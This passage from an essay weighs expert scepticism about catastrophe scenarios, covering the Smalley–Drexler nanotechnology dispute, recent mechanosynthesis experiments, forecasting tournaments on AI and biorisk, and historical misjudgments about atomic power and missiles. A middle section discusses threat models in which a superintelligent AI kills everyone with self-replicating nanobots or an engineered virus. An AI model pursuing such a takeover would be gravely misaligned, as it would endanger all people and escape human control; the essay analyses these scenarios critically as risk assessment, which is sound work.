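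Smalley was known for two objections. An assembler would need several tiny fingers to control all the atoms in a reaction, and the fingers would be too fat to fit because they are also made of atoms. They would also be too sticky, since an atom that bonded to a finger might not come off. Drexler answered that he had never proposed fingers. The atoms in a molecule are already bonded to one another, so a machine only has to bring two molecules together in the right position, as enzymes do in cells.

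Smalley then asked how a machine could use enzymes. They work only in water, he wrote, so they can't build anything that water would destroy, and biology has never made steel or a crystal of silicon. Drexler replied that his factories would contain no enzymes. Conveyors and positioning devices, he said, would bring the molecules together without liquid and prevent most unwanted reactions by keeping other molecules away. If a reaction still gave the wrong product, engineers could change the positions, the reactants or the neighbouring chemical groups, or make something else.

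In his last letter Smalley agreed that a robot arm pushing two molecules together would cause a reaction, but he thought it would usually be the wrong one. He had never seen a convincing argument that more than a very few reactions would work reliably. He also took Drexler's failure to provide a working strategy as a silent admission that the idea couldn't work. These objections reflect what chemists knew how to do in 2003 rather than a physical limit, and Drexler's failure to provide a strategy is especially weak evidence that none exists.

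Both men had a stake in the answer. Smalley championed a national research programme in nanotechnology and feared that talk of runaway robots would reduce public support for it. He accused Drexler of frightening children. Drexler had built his career on the idea that Smalley called impossible. He quoted Smalley's own saying back to him, that scientists who call something impossible are probably wrong, while those who call it possible probably underestimate how long it will take. The Foresight Institute's *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology* reproduces a letter from the following June, in which Drexler wrote that some scientists endorsed Smalley's conclusions but none would endorse his claim that controlled synthesis needs water. Drexler had co-founded the institute, so this is not a neutral survey of chemists.

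*Molecular Self-Assembly* (2006), a National Research Council study requested by the US Congress, sided with neither man. It found that the arguments for assemblers relied on accepted science but required tools that nobody could yet build. In its view, nobody could reliably predict how fast, accurate or efficient such machines would become. It compared the work to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 paper on space travel by rocket, which appeared 54 years before Sputnik. It also mentioned a protein complex in photosynthesis that works outside ordinary watery surroundings, which counts somewhat against Smalley's rule about enzymes.

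### What experimenters have managed since

In the early 2000s Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, two theorists who followed Drexler, began a project that aimed to have nanofactories on the market by 2030. In *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* (2023), titotal, a pseudonymous physicist who simulates very small structures, investigated what had become of it. The project had produced about a dozen peer-reviewed papers, and all of its listed publications seemed to be theory or simulation. One paper examined how a tool might place a pair of carbon atoms on a diamond surface, which titotal compares to laying a brick by gluing it to your hand, gluing it to the wall and then tearing your hand away. In that paper's simulations the better of two tools failed four times out of five, although a later paper reported success every time.

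The project's only experimental team, under Philip Moriarty at the University of Nottingham, spent ten months on diamond and got a few blurred images. It then switched to silicon, which is much easier to prepare. titotal guessed that nanofactories were at least 60 years away at the current rate of research, if anyone could build them at all. Believers had been far too optimistic. In 1999 Eliezer Yudkowsky, later the best-known writer on AI extinction, predicted that molecular nanotechnology would arrive by 2010.

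In 2023, placing even one pair of carbon atoms still looked too hard. Researchers have now done it many times, though on silicon rather than diamond. *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* (Cowie, Deimert and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments at CBN Nano Technologies in Ottawa. Researchers there stood tall molecules on a silicon surface and lowered a flat silicon chip towards one of them, at four degrees above absolute zero. A carbon pair at the tip of the molecule bonded to a chosen spot on the chip and broke off the molecule when the chip moved away.

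This worked in 184 of 197 attempts, or 93%, and more complicated steps worked between 84% and 97% of the time. The team drew an X out of nine carbon pairs and added pairs to existing ones to make chains of four carbon atoms. Freitas and Merkle co-wrote the paper, and *Mechanosynthesis*, an online overview of the company's work, connects it to their two decades of theory.

Experiments on bare silicon come closer to testing Smalley's last objection. In *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026) found that the same kind of tool left its carbon pair behind in only 107 of 197 attempts. It often pulled a silicon atom out of the surface instead, the sort of trouble Smalley had predicted. The researchers then swapped one germanium atom in the tool for carbon and shortened its legs. The new tool removed silicon in all 163 attempts. Cowie and colleagues had made the tool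 more likely to leave its carbon behind by coating the silicon with hydrogen and baring only the spots where they wanted carbon. For these few reactions, Drexler was right that engineers could deal with wrong products by changing the reactants or their surroundings.

A factory is still a very long way off. If each step succeeds with probability p, a structure that takes n steps comes out perfect with probability pⁿ. At 93% per step, a 100-step structure would come out perfect about once in 1,400 attempts unless the machine could correct its mistakes. Blue and colleagues can already remove some stray silicon atoms, which they call a preliminary form of error correction. Drexler expected millions of chemical steps per second, each as reliable as a switch in a computer.

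The table sorts the chemists' objections by putting the test question to each of them.

| Objection | Kind of objection | Would it stand against a far more capable builder? |
|---|---|---|
| Fingers are too fat and sticky to handle single atoms | Physical limit | Yes, but Drexler's design has no fingers |
| Precise chemistry needs a liquid | Smalley presented it as a physical limit | Not as a general rule, since the Ottawa team works in a vacuum |
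| Pushing molecules together usually causes the wrong reaction | No known method | No for a few reactions, and unknown for the rest |
| Very few reactions will ever be reliable | No known method | Unknown, because few teams have tried to add to the list |
| Diamond is too hard to prepare and image | No known method, and too much skill | Probably not |
| Errors build up as products get larger | Physical limit for a machine that can't correct errors | Only if the builder can't add error correction |

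### Nanobots in AI scenarios

Yudkowsky has used such machines to illustrate how a superintelligent AI might kill everyone. In the passage that titotal quotes, the AI makes "diamondoid bacteria", which copy themselves using sunlight and four common elements from the air. They spread around the world on the wind, hide in people's blood and strike on a timer. Yudkowsky seems to have coined the phrase "diamondoid bacteria". To most chemists, *diamondoids* are cage-shaped molecules of carbon and hydrogen, and nobody has made bacteria out of them.

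Some objections to nanobots come from physics. The online essay *grey goo is unlikely* points out that large temperature differences can't last at very small scales, so a nanobot couldn't melt material in one spot as a 3D printer does. A nanobot made largely of a rare element would also struggle to find more of it, just as a shortage of iron often limits the growth of algae and bacteria. A superintelligent designer would be bound by the same limits but could choose a design that works within them. Yudkowsky's nanobots don't obviously need to melt anything or use rare elements, although the tool used in Ottawa to place carbon does contain germanium, which the air can't supply.

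Most of titotal's case is about missing methods and slow work. An accurate simulation of a chemical reaction can take days or weeks on a supercomputer and is still an approximation. Someone also has to order parts, prepare samples and find out why the last experiment failed. Moriarty, whom titotal consulted, thought Yudkowsky's scenario was a very long way off.

A reader called Veedrac objected in the comments that these are difficulties for human researchers, and that only an argument from physics could show what a superintelligence can't do. An example would be an argument that forming the necessary chemical bonds takes more energy than such a small machine could store. Another commenter, Portia, replied that the problems people have met are the only detailed evidence anyone has.

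Veedrac is right that titotal found no physical limit. The 60-year guess assumes people working at the pace of 2023, so it can't be used to estimate how long a far more capable AI would need. The practical difficulties are still evidence about how the AI would have to proceed. The Ottawa team learned how its tools behave from hundreds of trials on custom-built equipment. An AI with a better grasp of chemistry might need fewer trials, but it would probably need some, and a laboratory to run them in, and people might notice.

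This matters most for scenarios in which everyone dies without warning. The commenter faul_sname argued that those scenarios depend on nanotechnology, because it would let an AI build its own hardware without visible factories or supply chains. Veedrac answered that Yudkowsky often says his case doesn't depend on nanotechnology, and expected practical difficulties to push an AI towards simpler means such as ordinary biotechnology. The chemists' doubts should therefore greatly lower the probability of a surprise nanobot attack in the next few years, but hardly change the probability of an attack with an engineered virus.

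## Checking how well experts' forecasts have turned out

Most objections to AI scenarios depend on an expert's judgment of what people or machines will manage to do, and few rest on a physical limit. A reader who can't check that judgment can still look at how similar judgments have turned out. Goldman thought track records might be the best evidence a layperson has. Nobody has a track record on AI catastrophes, but since 2022 researchers have collected forecasts on nearer-term questions about AI, biology and climate technology, and some of those questions now have answers.

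### When experience produces good judgment

Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career running experiments in which people's intuitions, including those of professionals, turned out to be wrong. Gary Klein studied fire commanders who made good decisions under pressure without comparing options. When Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, set out to map their disagreement, they found that they mostly agreed. They concluded that an expert's intuition deserves trust if two conditions hold:

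- The environment is regular enough that signs the expert can observe reliably go with what happens next.
- The expert has had long practice in it, with feedback that is quick and unambiguous.

Some nurses in intensive-care wards for newborns could tell that a baby had a dangerous infection before its blood test came back positive. Babies who are falling ill show signs, and the nurses soon learned whether they had been right. Stock traders don't have this advantage, because any public sign that a share will rise has already raised its price. Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein mention an early twentieth-century physician who often correctly predicted which patients would develop typhoid, because he felt their tongues with unwashed hands and infected them.

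One person can meet the conditions for some tasks and fail them for others. Kahneman and Klein call this *fractionated expertise* and think it is the norm. Auditors who are good with accounts receivable may be poor at spotting fraud, and weather forecasters predict rain better than hail. A virologist has watched many cell cultures thrive or die, so she can probably tell which of her own will fail. She has had little feedback on how untrained people do without a teacher, and none on what AI models will be able to do in 2030. She may still feel equally sure of her judgment on all three. Kahneman thinks professionals become overconfident partly because frequent feedback on their short-term judgments makes them trust their long-term ones.

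According to Kahneman and Klein, engineers and logistics specialists typically resist requests to judge matters outside their competence, and their work has standard methods, clear feedback and direct consequences for error. That is a reason to take a production engineer's doubts about an ordinary factory seriously. It is a weaker reason to trust their doubts about a factory that builds copies of itself, because no engineer has had any practice with one. Kahneman and Klein say that in warfare, as in poker, good moves reliably raise the chance of success without guaranteeing it. But few officers fight many wars, so their feedback comes largely from exercises.

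Long-range political forecasting offers neither regular patterns nor prompt feedback. According to Harford's *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (2026), the psychologist Philip Tetlock was struck in the 1980s by how fundamentally eminent analysts disagreed about the Cold War. Tetlock's long study of such experts found that they predicted distant events no better than untrained newspaper readers. But a tournament that an American intelligence research agency sponsored from 2011 to 2015 showed that researchers who keep score can identify people who forecast much better than the rest, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). Generalists with such a record are called *superforecasters*.

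### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and domain experts. It rewarded them for accurate forecasts and for persuasive arguments about long-term dangers, according to its summary, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. They made forecasts on 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. By mid-2025, the answers to 38 of the questions were known.

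Superforecasters and experts answering within their own fields were almost equally accurate on those 38, as the institute reported in *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a gap that chance could easily produce. Educated members of the public did far worse, scoring at about the tournament's third percentile. Knowing a field therefore helped, but on average no more than being good at forecasting did.

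The averages hide large errors in both directions. The table shows the probability each group assigned to what happened on the AI questions, and each group's median forecast for climate technology.

| Question | Domain experts | Superforecasters | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI reaches gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% | Reached in July 2025 |
| AI's score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% | Much higher than expected |
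| AI's score on MMLU, an exam covering many subjects | 25% | 7.2% | Much higher than expected |
| AI's score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% | Much higher than expected |
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, 2024 | $3.50 per kg | $4.50 per kg | $7.50 per kg |
| Carbon dioxide that machines captured from the air, 2024 | 600,000 tonnes | 320,000 tonnes | 10,000 tonnes |

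The domain experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did in every row of the table, which made them less wrong about AI but more wrong about climate technology. Their forecast for carbon capture was 60 times too high, while the superforecasters' was 32 times too high. The table does little to show that either group understood technology better in general.

The mathematics result counts noticeably in the experts' favour, because they gave it nearly four times the probability that the superforecasters did. A surprising event can reveal more about differences in forecasters' accuracy than another year without a pandemic. But the four AI results aren't independent tests, because they all depended on how fast the same kind of model improved. Anyone who underestimated that was likely to miss several at once.

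An earlier experiment by the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt had a similar result. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes how AI experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress on tests such as MATH between 2021 and 2023. By the second year the AI experts had corrected for this, but the superforecasters' forecasts were still too low. AI experts may therefore deserve extra weight on questions about what AI will be able to do in the near term.

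The errors about hydrogen and carbon capture matter for scenarios that need new factories. Forecasters underestimated software and overestimated heavy equipment, which gives some support to manufacturers who say that physical things take longer than people think. That support is weak because it rests on only two heavy-equipment technologies, both depended on subsidies and willing buyers, and neither shows how quickly AI-run factories could expand.

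Individual forecasters also did no better than two rules that require no expertise, one predicting that nothing will change and the other extending the current trend. The questions favored these rules, because many were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Still, the result fits older research. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies that compared human judgments with mechanical ones, mostly in medicine and clinical psychology. The mechanical judgments were better in 63 studies and the human ones in 8, with no difference in the other 65. Much of the mechanical advantage came from consistency, since people often give different answers when they see the same case twice.

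Taking the median of everyone's forecasts removes some of this inconsistency, and it improved accuracy in the tournament by about one standard deviation. There is weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but none that it beat extrapolating the trend. Readers should therefore ask for a specific reason when an expert predicts a break from a trend. These rules don't help with catastrophes, however, because a rule that always predicts no change will be right every year until a catastrophe happens.

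### Accuracy and views on long-run risk

The institute had hoped to use the short-run questions to find out whose long-run forecasts to trust. But the correlations between short-run accuracy and forecasts of the various risks by 2100 were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant, so these results give readers no reason to favor either the more worried or the less worried forecasters. The correlations may be weak partly because 38 questions, many of them about unlikely events, don't measure skill very precisely. More questions will have answers in 2030.

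Until then, track records can't settle even very large disagreements. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives experts' estimates of an AI-related catastrophe as 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050. The panel that Saeri and colleagues surveyed gave 21% by 2030 for a single category of risk if nobody took new precautions. Different definitions and assumptions must explain some of that gap, but readers can't use short-run scores to decide how much weight to give each group on the rest.

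Specialists weren't always the doubters, either. Williams reports in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* that the tournament's superforecasters generally gave lower probabilities of biological catastrophe than its biorisk experts did. The one exception was a catastrophe from a natural pathogen, which the superforecasters put at 1% and the experts at 0.85%. People who choose to work on biological risk are probably more worried about it than other biologists, so these forecasts don't show what biologists in general think. They do give a reader who hears that "the experts doubt it" a reason to ask which experts are meant.

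### Forecasts of an AI-assisted epidemic

In 2025 the institute asked much more specific questions about biology. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters about large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots. According to the institute's memo on the study, 59% of the experts reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, and another 17% in laboratory biology alone. Most of the experts therefore had a laboratory background, which Saeri and colleagues hadn't required of their panel.

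The median expert saw a 0.3% chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The survey then asked how likely this would be if AI had reached various abilities. If AI could match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test, the median forecast rose to 1.5%. The superforecasters gave similar answers.

The experts also considered a world in which AI enabled half of all non-experts to make live influenza virus. Their median forecast for that world was 1.25%, falling to 0.4% if AI companies stopped users from getting round their models' safeguards and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. Oddly, they gave a lower figure for this world than for one in which AI only did well on a test. Perhaps they thought an AI that good at troubleshooting would also help with worse viruses than influenza. But it would be unwise to treat any of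 these numbers as precise.

The troubleshooting test is the *Virology Capabilities Test* (VCT). TakeOverBench's *Biological weapons development* describes its 322 questions, each of which presents an experiment, often with an image, and asks what went wrong or what to do next. A question might show cells under a microscope and ask why they are dying. The test's makers wanted questions that mattered for competent laboratory work and were hard to answer by searching the web, and other experts reviewed them. The questions are difficult, and Claude Opus 4.5, a model from Anthropic, answered 48% correctly.

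Most of the experts expected AI to reach the abilities in the survey between 2030 and 2040. Within months, the institute and SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model already matched the best of five teams of virologists on the test, which most participants hadn't expected until after 2030. *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the institute's account of the results, dates o3's performance to April 2025. It adds that AI had probably reached another of the listed abilities, doing well on long questions about creating biological threats.

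These forecasts were far off, even though they concerned the experts' own subject. The experts knew what the virology questions demanded, and the superforecasters knew how to forecast, but both groups misjudged how quickly the models were improving. A virologist who says that chatbots don't know enough to help should be able to say which model she tried and when.

A high score doesn't necessarily mean that a model gives useful help. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) point out that such tests cover knowledge and short tasks on a screen. They leave out manual skill, and they don't show whether a beginner would know what to ask or be able to use the answer. The biodefence researcher Stephen Turner makes a similar argument in *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (2026), which is largely about the gap between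 such measurements and an estimate of real-world risk.

Forecasters seem to have discounted the test once AI had passed it. If they had updated as the 2025 study predicted, their estimate of the annual risk should have risen to about 1.5%. In a later survey by the same institute, the median forecaster still gave 0.3% for 2028. The two surveys had different panels, and the later one also counted outbreaks that did $1 trillion of damage, which should have pushed the figure up. Some respondents may not have heard about o3's score, and others may have decided that the test mattered less than it had seemed to. Either way, people may not update their beliefs the way they say they would.

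Conditional forecasts are hard to check because nobody can score one whose condition never comes true. AI may not solve this soon. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, says that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, but lists conditional questions among the remaining challenges.

### Forecasting a laboratory trial

The later survey had a more concrete purpose because it concerned a *randomized controlled trial* being run by Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology. The trial's 153 participants, who had little or no laboratory experience, spent eight weeks in the summer of 2025 on tasks that model the making of a virus. All of them could use the internet, and about half, chosen at random, could also use AI models, so that a difference in results between the groups could be attributed to AI access. The main result was the share of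 each group that finished three core tasks.

Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the results before they were known (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). The table shows the median forecasts. The last column is success with AI divided by success without it, a simple measure of *uplift*, or how much better people do with AI than with other resources.

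| Group | Number of forecasters | Success with internet only | Success with internet and AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 17 | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| Superforecasters | 30 | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| All forecasters | 77 | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Actual result | – | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The other 30 forecasters were biosecurity experts, whose medians fell between those of the virologists and the superforecasters. Most forecasters overestimated how well the beginners would do, and the virologists, who knew the work best, made the highest forecasts.

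The virologists' forecasts were too high, even allowing for the trial's small numbers. Only 5 of 76 people finished without AI and 4 of 77 with it, so the underlying success rates are uncertain. Standard 95% intervals run from about 3% to 15% without AI and from 2% to 13% with it. The superforecasters' 8% forecast for people without AI is inside the first interval, and their 16% forecast for people with AI is just outside the second. The virologists' forecasts of 30% and 40% are far above both intervals.

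It is much less certain that virologists in general would forecast worse than superforecasters. When Parry and colleagues compared the virologists with everyone else, the p-value was 0.065 for the group with AI and 0.179 for the group without. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least that large by chance if the groups had the same views, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. The evidence for a difference between superforecasters and all the experts was weaker still, with p-values of 0.239 and 0.727. Parry and colleagues also redrew their sample of forecasters many times at random, and the ranking of the three groups stayed the same in more than 75% of the redraws. They take this to suggest that the ranking is robust, which seems generous because it may have changed in nearly a quarter of the redraws.

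The virologists look better in the last column. Dividing one median by another is crude, but it suggests that they expected AI to raise success by about a third, while the superforecasters expected AI to double it. Hong and colleagues later pooled the data from all the trial's tasks and estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, though anything from 0.74 to 2.62 was plausible. The virologists' ratio was closer to that estimate than the superforecasters'. The virologists' main mistake was about what beginners could do without AI.

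In the two studies, biologists underestimated how well AI would do on a virology test and overestimated how well beginners would do in the lab. These results suggest giving less weight to a biologist's doubt about a scenario when it rests on AI's lack of knowledge, and more when it rests on amateurs' lack of skill. On this evidence, specialists who stress how often amateurs fail are correcting many of their colleagues' tendency to expect too much of beginners.

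### Why specialists might misjudge beginners

People who do this work for a living may be the worst at predicting how hard others find it, probably in part because they don't notice everything they know. Kahneman and Klein write that skilled judges are often unaware of the cues that guide them. Nurses who could spot infected babies couldn't at first explain how they did it. Researchers had to go through particular cases with them to find the signs, some of which hadn't yet appeared in the medical literature. In the same way, a virologist may think of a procedure as a few simple steps because she no longer notices the small corrections she makes.

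The beginners a virologist has met also differ from Active Site's participants. Students in a university laboratory have usually chosen the subject and passed courses in it, and someone nearby can warn them before they ruin a week's work. Active Site's participants received safety training but no laboratory instruction, and had to pick their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. A virologist has probably never seen people work like that, so she hasn't had the feedback that Kahneman and Klein's second condition requires.

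She might also have judged each task fairly well but failed to multiply the probabilities. If a beginner has a two-in-three chance at each of three independent tasks, the chance of finishing all three is only 30%, which is also the virologists' median forecast. Two in three was a reasonable guess for growing human cells, which 55% of the participants without AI managed, but the other tasks were much harder.

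Some participants also failed for reasons unrelated to biology. Of the 153 people in the trial, 25 left early or missed too many sessions, and the main analysis counted them as failures. An expert thinking about cells and DNA can easily forget that people quit. A superforecaster who knows nothing about cell culture may begin by asking how many people finish a difficult eight-week project, which is a better starting point. Nobody has tested whether these explanations apply to the 17 virologists, some of whom may have read the question differently.

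Experts in other fields could make the same kind of mistake. An experienced production engineer might overestimate how quickly a new workforce could learn to run a plant, and an officer might overestimate how well untrained fighters could use a complicated weapon. Either mistake would make a dangerous scenario look easier than it is. A reader can guard against this by asking how many complete beginners the expert has seen attempt the task without help, and how many finished.

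### How the forecasters changed their minds

Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again, this time knowing the trial's results and one another's forecasts. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

That small change is reasonable, even though the forecasters had expected AI to help much more than it did. The outbreaks they were forecasting included laboratory accidents, which don't involve beginners using chatbots. The people most likely to make a biological weapon may not be beginners, and the AI models of 2028 will differ from those of 2025. A trial that tests one step of a pathway should change the forecast for that step a lot and the forecast for the whole pathway less. Parry and colleagues found that forecasters followed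 this pattern, cutting their estimates of a beginner's ability to produce a virus from start to finish by much more than their estimates of an outbreak.

Seeing the evidence also brought the forecasts closer together. In the first survey, the middle half of the forecasts of outbreak risk ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range, and the range was much narrower in the second. Some of the narrowing may have come from forecasters seeing what others thought rather than from the trial itself, so the later forecasts may not be independent.

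Parry and colleagues then looked at the 15 people who had predicted the trial most accurately. Ten were superforecasters, five were biosecurity experts and none was a virologist. Their median estimate of the outbreak risk started at 0.18% and ended at 0.10%, somewhat below the rest. As in the tournament, the people who were more accurate on a near-term question differed only slightly from the others on the larger risk.

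So few people finished that the trial's data are consistent with AI having cut the success rate by three quarters or more than doubled it. The trial is also only one event on which to judge three groups of forecasters, and even the tournament's 38 questions weren't enough to show whether experts or superforecasters were more accurate. Finally, the trial used AI models from mid-2025, which perform worse than those from 2026. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) found that the models in the trial often gave participants wrong advice.

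The forecasters expected later models to help more, but only slightly. They predicted that 7% of beginners with AI would finish the core tasks if Active Site repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% if it did so in 2030. The 2030 figure implies that several more years of AI progress would barely double the 2025 success rate. Forecasters have been too cautious about AI's progress on almost every test so far, so the actual rate could be considerably higher. If a new trial found 25% succeeding with AI and 5% without, their median estimate of the outbreak risk would rise to 0.7%, and at 50% with AI it would rise to 1.3%.

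## Past cases where insiders wrongly dismissed a forecast

The forecasts that researchers have scored so far mostly looked only a few years ahead, so evidence on how experts' doubts hold up over longer periods has to come from history. In several well-known cases, leading figures dismissed a technology that later worked. Four such cases can show how someone who knows a field well comes to misjudge it, and whether an outsider could have noticed at the time. They can't show how often insiders are wrong, because people remember these mistakes better than correct dismissals.

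### Rutherford on atomic power

In 1932 John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton, physicists at Ernest Rutherford's laboratory in Cambridge, split lithium nuclei by firing protons at them. A newspaper announced that splitting the atom might multiply the electrical power available to mankind 160 times, according to New Zealand Geographic's *The importance of being Ernest*. H. G. Wells had already imagined industry running on atomic energy in *The World Set Free*, a novel he wrote in 1913, in which atomic bombs also destroy the world's major cities in a war set in 1956.

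In a speech at Leicester on 11 September 1933, Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, rejected hopes of getting power from atoms. Reports of his words differ. The notes to *Reminiscences* (1968), by Szilard, a physicist who read about the speech in London, quote a summary in Nature that called these hopes "the merest moonshine". The Times, as quoted by Today in Science History, reported him as saying that anyone who expected power from transforming "these atoms" was talking moonshine. "These atoms" may have meant only the ones physicists were then splitting. The notes to Szilard's memoirs also quote a broader statement from a 1939 biography of Rutherford, in which he said that physicists were "not likely ever" to control atomic energy well enough for it to have commercial value.

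Rutherford's reasoning was sound for the method he had in mind. *Advent calendar 23* (2011), a post on the physics blog Backreaction, explains that he was discussing reactions that physicists set off with a beam of protons from an accelerator. The accelerator uses energy on every proton, and nearly all of them miss. A proton that hits a nucleus can release far more energy than it carried, but hits are too rare to make up for the energy lost on the misses. That is still true, and no power station works this way.

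Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Berlin that spring, was thinking about the speech as he crossed Southampton Row in London when he realised that the reaction might keep itself going. Neutrons have no electric charge, so nuclei don't repel them as they repel protons. If a neutron split a nucleus that released two neutrons, those two could split two more nuclei, which would release four neutrons, and so on. After about 80 doublings, the reaction would have split the nuclei in roughly a kilogram of uranium, and the experimenters would have needed to supply only the first neutron.

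Szilard applied for a patent on the chain reaction in spring 1934, but he didn't know which element would sustain one. He first suspected beryllium, because other physicists had published a wrong figure for the mass of helium. He then wanted to test all 92 elements and thought £2,000 would be enough. The chemist Chaim Weizmann tried to raise the money and failed. After disappointing experiments on indium, Szilard wrote to the British Admiralty on 21 December 1938 to withdraw the patent.

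A few weeks later Szilard heard that Otto Hahn had split uranium in Berlin. He borrowed $2,000 and rented a gram of radium, and on 3 March 1939 he and Walter Zinn took one afternoon to detect the neutrons he was hoping for. Enrico Fermi's team started the first self-sustaining reactor in Chicago in December 1942, nine years after the speech at Leicester.

A careful observer in 1933 could have seen that Rutherford's argument covered only one method. His objection would no longer hold if one reaction could set off the next, and the test question for any claim of impossibility would have revealed this. But nobody in 1933 could have known that an element able to sustain such a chain of reactions existed, and by the end of 1938 even Szilard had stopped looking for one. The observer should have rejected "not likely ever" without concluding that atomic power was coming.

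Physicists still disagreed about how to treat the possibility of a chain reaction after Hahn's discovery of fission. In early 1939 Fermi called a chain reaction in uranium a "remote possibility" and, when his colleague Isidor Rabi asked what that meant, said 10%. Rabi replied that 10% isn't remote if people may die of it. Szilard recalled that he and Fermi both wanted to be conservative, but Fermi thought this meant playing the possibility down, while Szilard thought it meant taking precautions in case it was real. Fermi's 10% may have been a fair estimate on the evidence he had, but it was high enough to justify the secrecy Szilard wanted.

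Rutherford may have taken atomic energy more seriously than the speech suggests. According to Science News' *Atomic Anatomy*, he understood how much energy the nucleus held and feared that people might release it before they had learned to live in peace. Readers who rely on an expert's most quotable sentence can easily miss such views.

### Leahy on the atomic bomb

Unlike Rutherford, Admiral William Leahy, chief of staff to Presidents Roosevelt and Truman, did not work in the field that would decide the question. In 1944 Vannevar Bush, who directed American wartime research, told the Secretary of War that an atomic bomb equal to about 10,000 tons of high explosive could be ready to demonstrate before 1 August 1945, according to Notre Dame Magazine's *A Momentous Rush to Judgment*. Bush explained the project to Truman in the spring of 1945, with Leahy present. Leahy called it the biggest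 fool thing the country had ever done and said, "The bomb will never go off, and I speak as an expert in explosives."

The quotation comes from Truman's memoirs, and history sites such as Digital History repeat it. Truman wrote them years afterwards, so the wording may not be exact, but Leahy admitted the mistake. In a passage that the quotation site Quotewise reproduces, he blamed his "original error" on his long experience with naval explosives. He had specialised in gunnery and once run the navy's Bureau of Ordnance.

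The army tested the bomb in New Mexico on 16 July 1945, and it exploded with the force of roughly 20,000 tons of TNT. The design worked more efficiently than many had predicted, as Anders notes in *Who Approved the Trinity Test* (1988). Admiral Leahy still doubted the weapon's killing power after the announcement that it had exploded over Hiroshima, according to Neumann's review of his memoirs, *As Leahy Saw It*.

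Some doubt was reasonable in early 1945. According to the U.S. Army Center of Military History's *Decision To Use the Atomic Bomb*, nobody could guarantee at the end of 1944 that the bomb would work. In the design that the army tested, ordinary explosives around a ball of plutonium had to go off at almost exactly the same moment to squeeze it from all sides, and an ordnance officer could have had good reason from experience to doubt the timing. But the bomb's power came from splitting nuclei, and Leahy's knowledge of guns and shells couldn't help him judge whether that would work. A listener who knew no physics could have discovered that Leahy's expertise didn't apply by asking him which step he expected to fail.

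### Leahy and the sceptics of AI-driven growth

Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, uses Leahy's remark to argue against people who doubt that AI could make the economy grow explosively. He writes that whether a chain reaction would work was a question for physicists, not admirals, and he thinks the same reasoning applies to AI. He assumes an AI that can do any work people can do, at a competitive cost. Using government data on 402 American industries, he calculates that a fully automated economy could double its physical output roughly every year.

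Some of the sceptics have made Leahy's mistake. Binder mentions an economist who estimated that AI would add about 1% to American output over a decade, in effect by assuming that AI would stay as it was in 2023. That assumption leaves out how capable AI will become, which is a question for AI researchers.

The story of the admiral and the bomb is a much weaker argument against a production engineer who doubts that factories could double every year. She knows about machine tools, building sites and supply chains, and would learn more from the record of wartime factory conversion. On factory growth she has the relevant expertise, as the physicists did on the bomb, while Binder, who trained as a physicist and studies existential risks, is closer to the admiral's position.

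The evidence was also much stronger in 1945 than it is for Binder's argument now. Physicists had been running reactors for more than two years, so they knew a chain reaction worked, whereas nobody has yet built an industry that copies itself without human labour. Binder's argument is closer to the one Szilard made in 1934, when he could say what would follow if a suitable element existed but couldn't name the element. Szilard was eventually right because uranium had the properties he needed, but anyone who trusted his first candidate would have been wrong.

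### Bush on intercontinental missiles

Bush was right about the atomic bomb but soon dismissed the intercontinental ballistic missile. *United States Air Force and the Emergence of the Intercontinental Ballistic Missile* (Gainor, 2011), a doctoral thesis that draws on government archives, covers this history in detail. In August 1945 a group of scientists led by the aerodynamicist Theodore von Kármán told the head of the army's air forces that engineers could build a rocket able to cross an ocean. In December Hugh Dryden, a member of the group, predicted that another war would probably begin with missiles launched from 1,000 to 6,000 miles away.

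The longest-range rocket in service had been the German V-2, which carried about a ton of explosive 200 miles. Bush told military planners in August 1945 that he doubted anyone could ever build a similar rocket that could fly more than 1,000 miles. On 3 December he told a Senate committee that a 3,000-mile rocket was "impossible today and will be impossible for many years".

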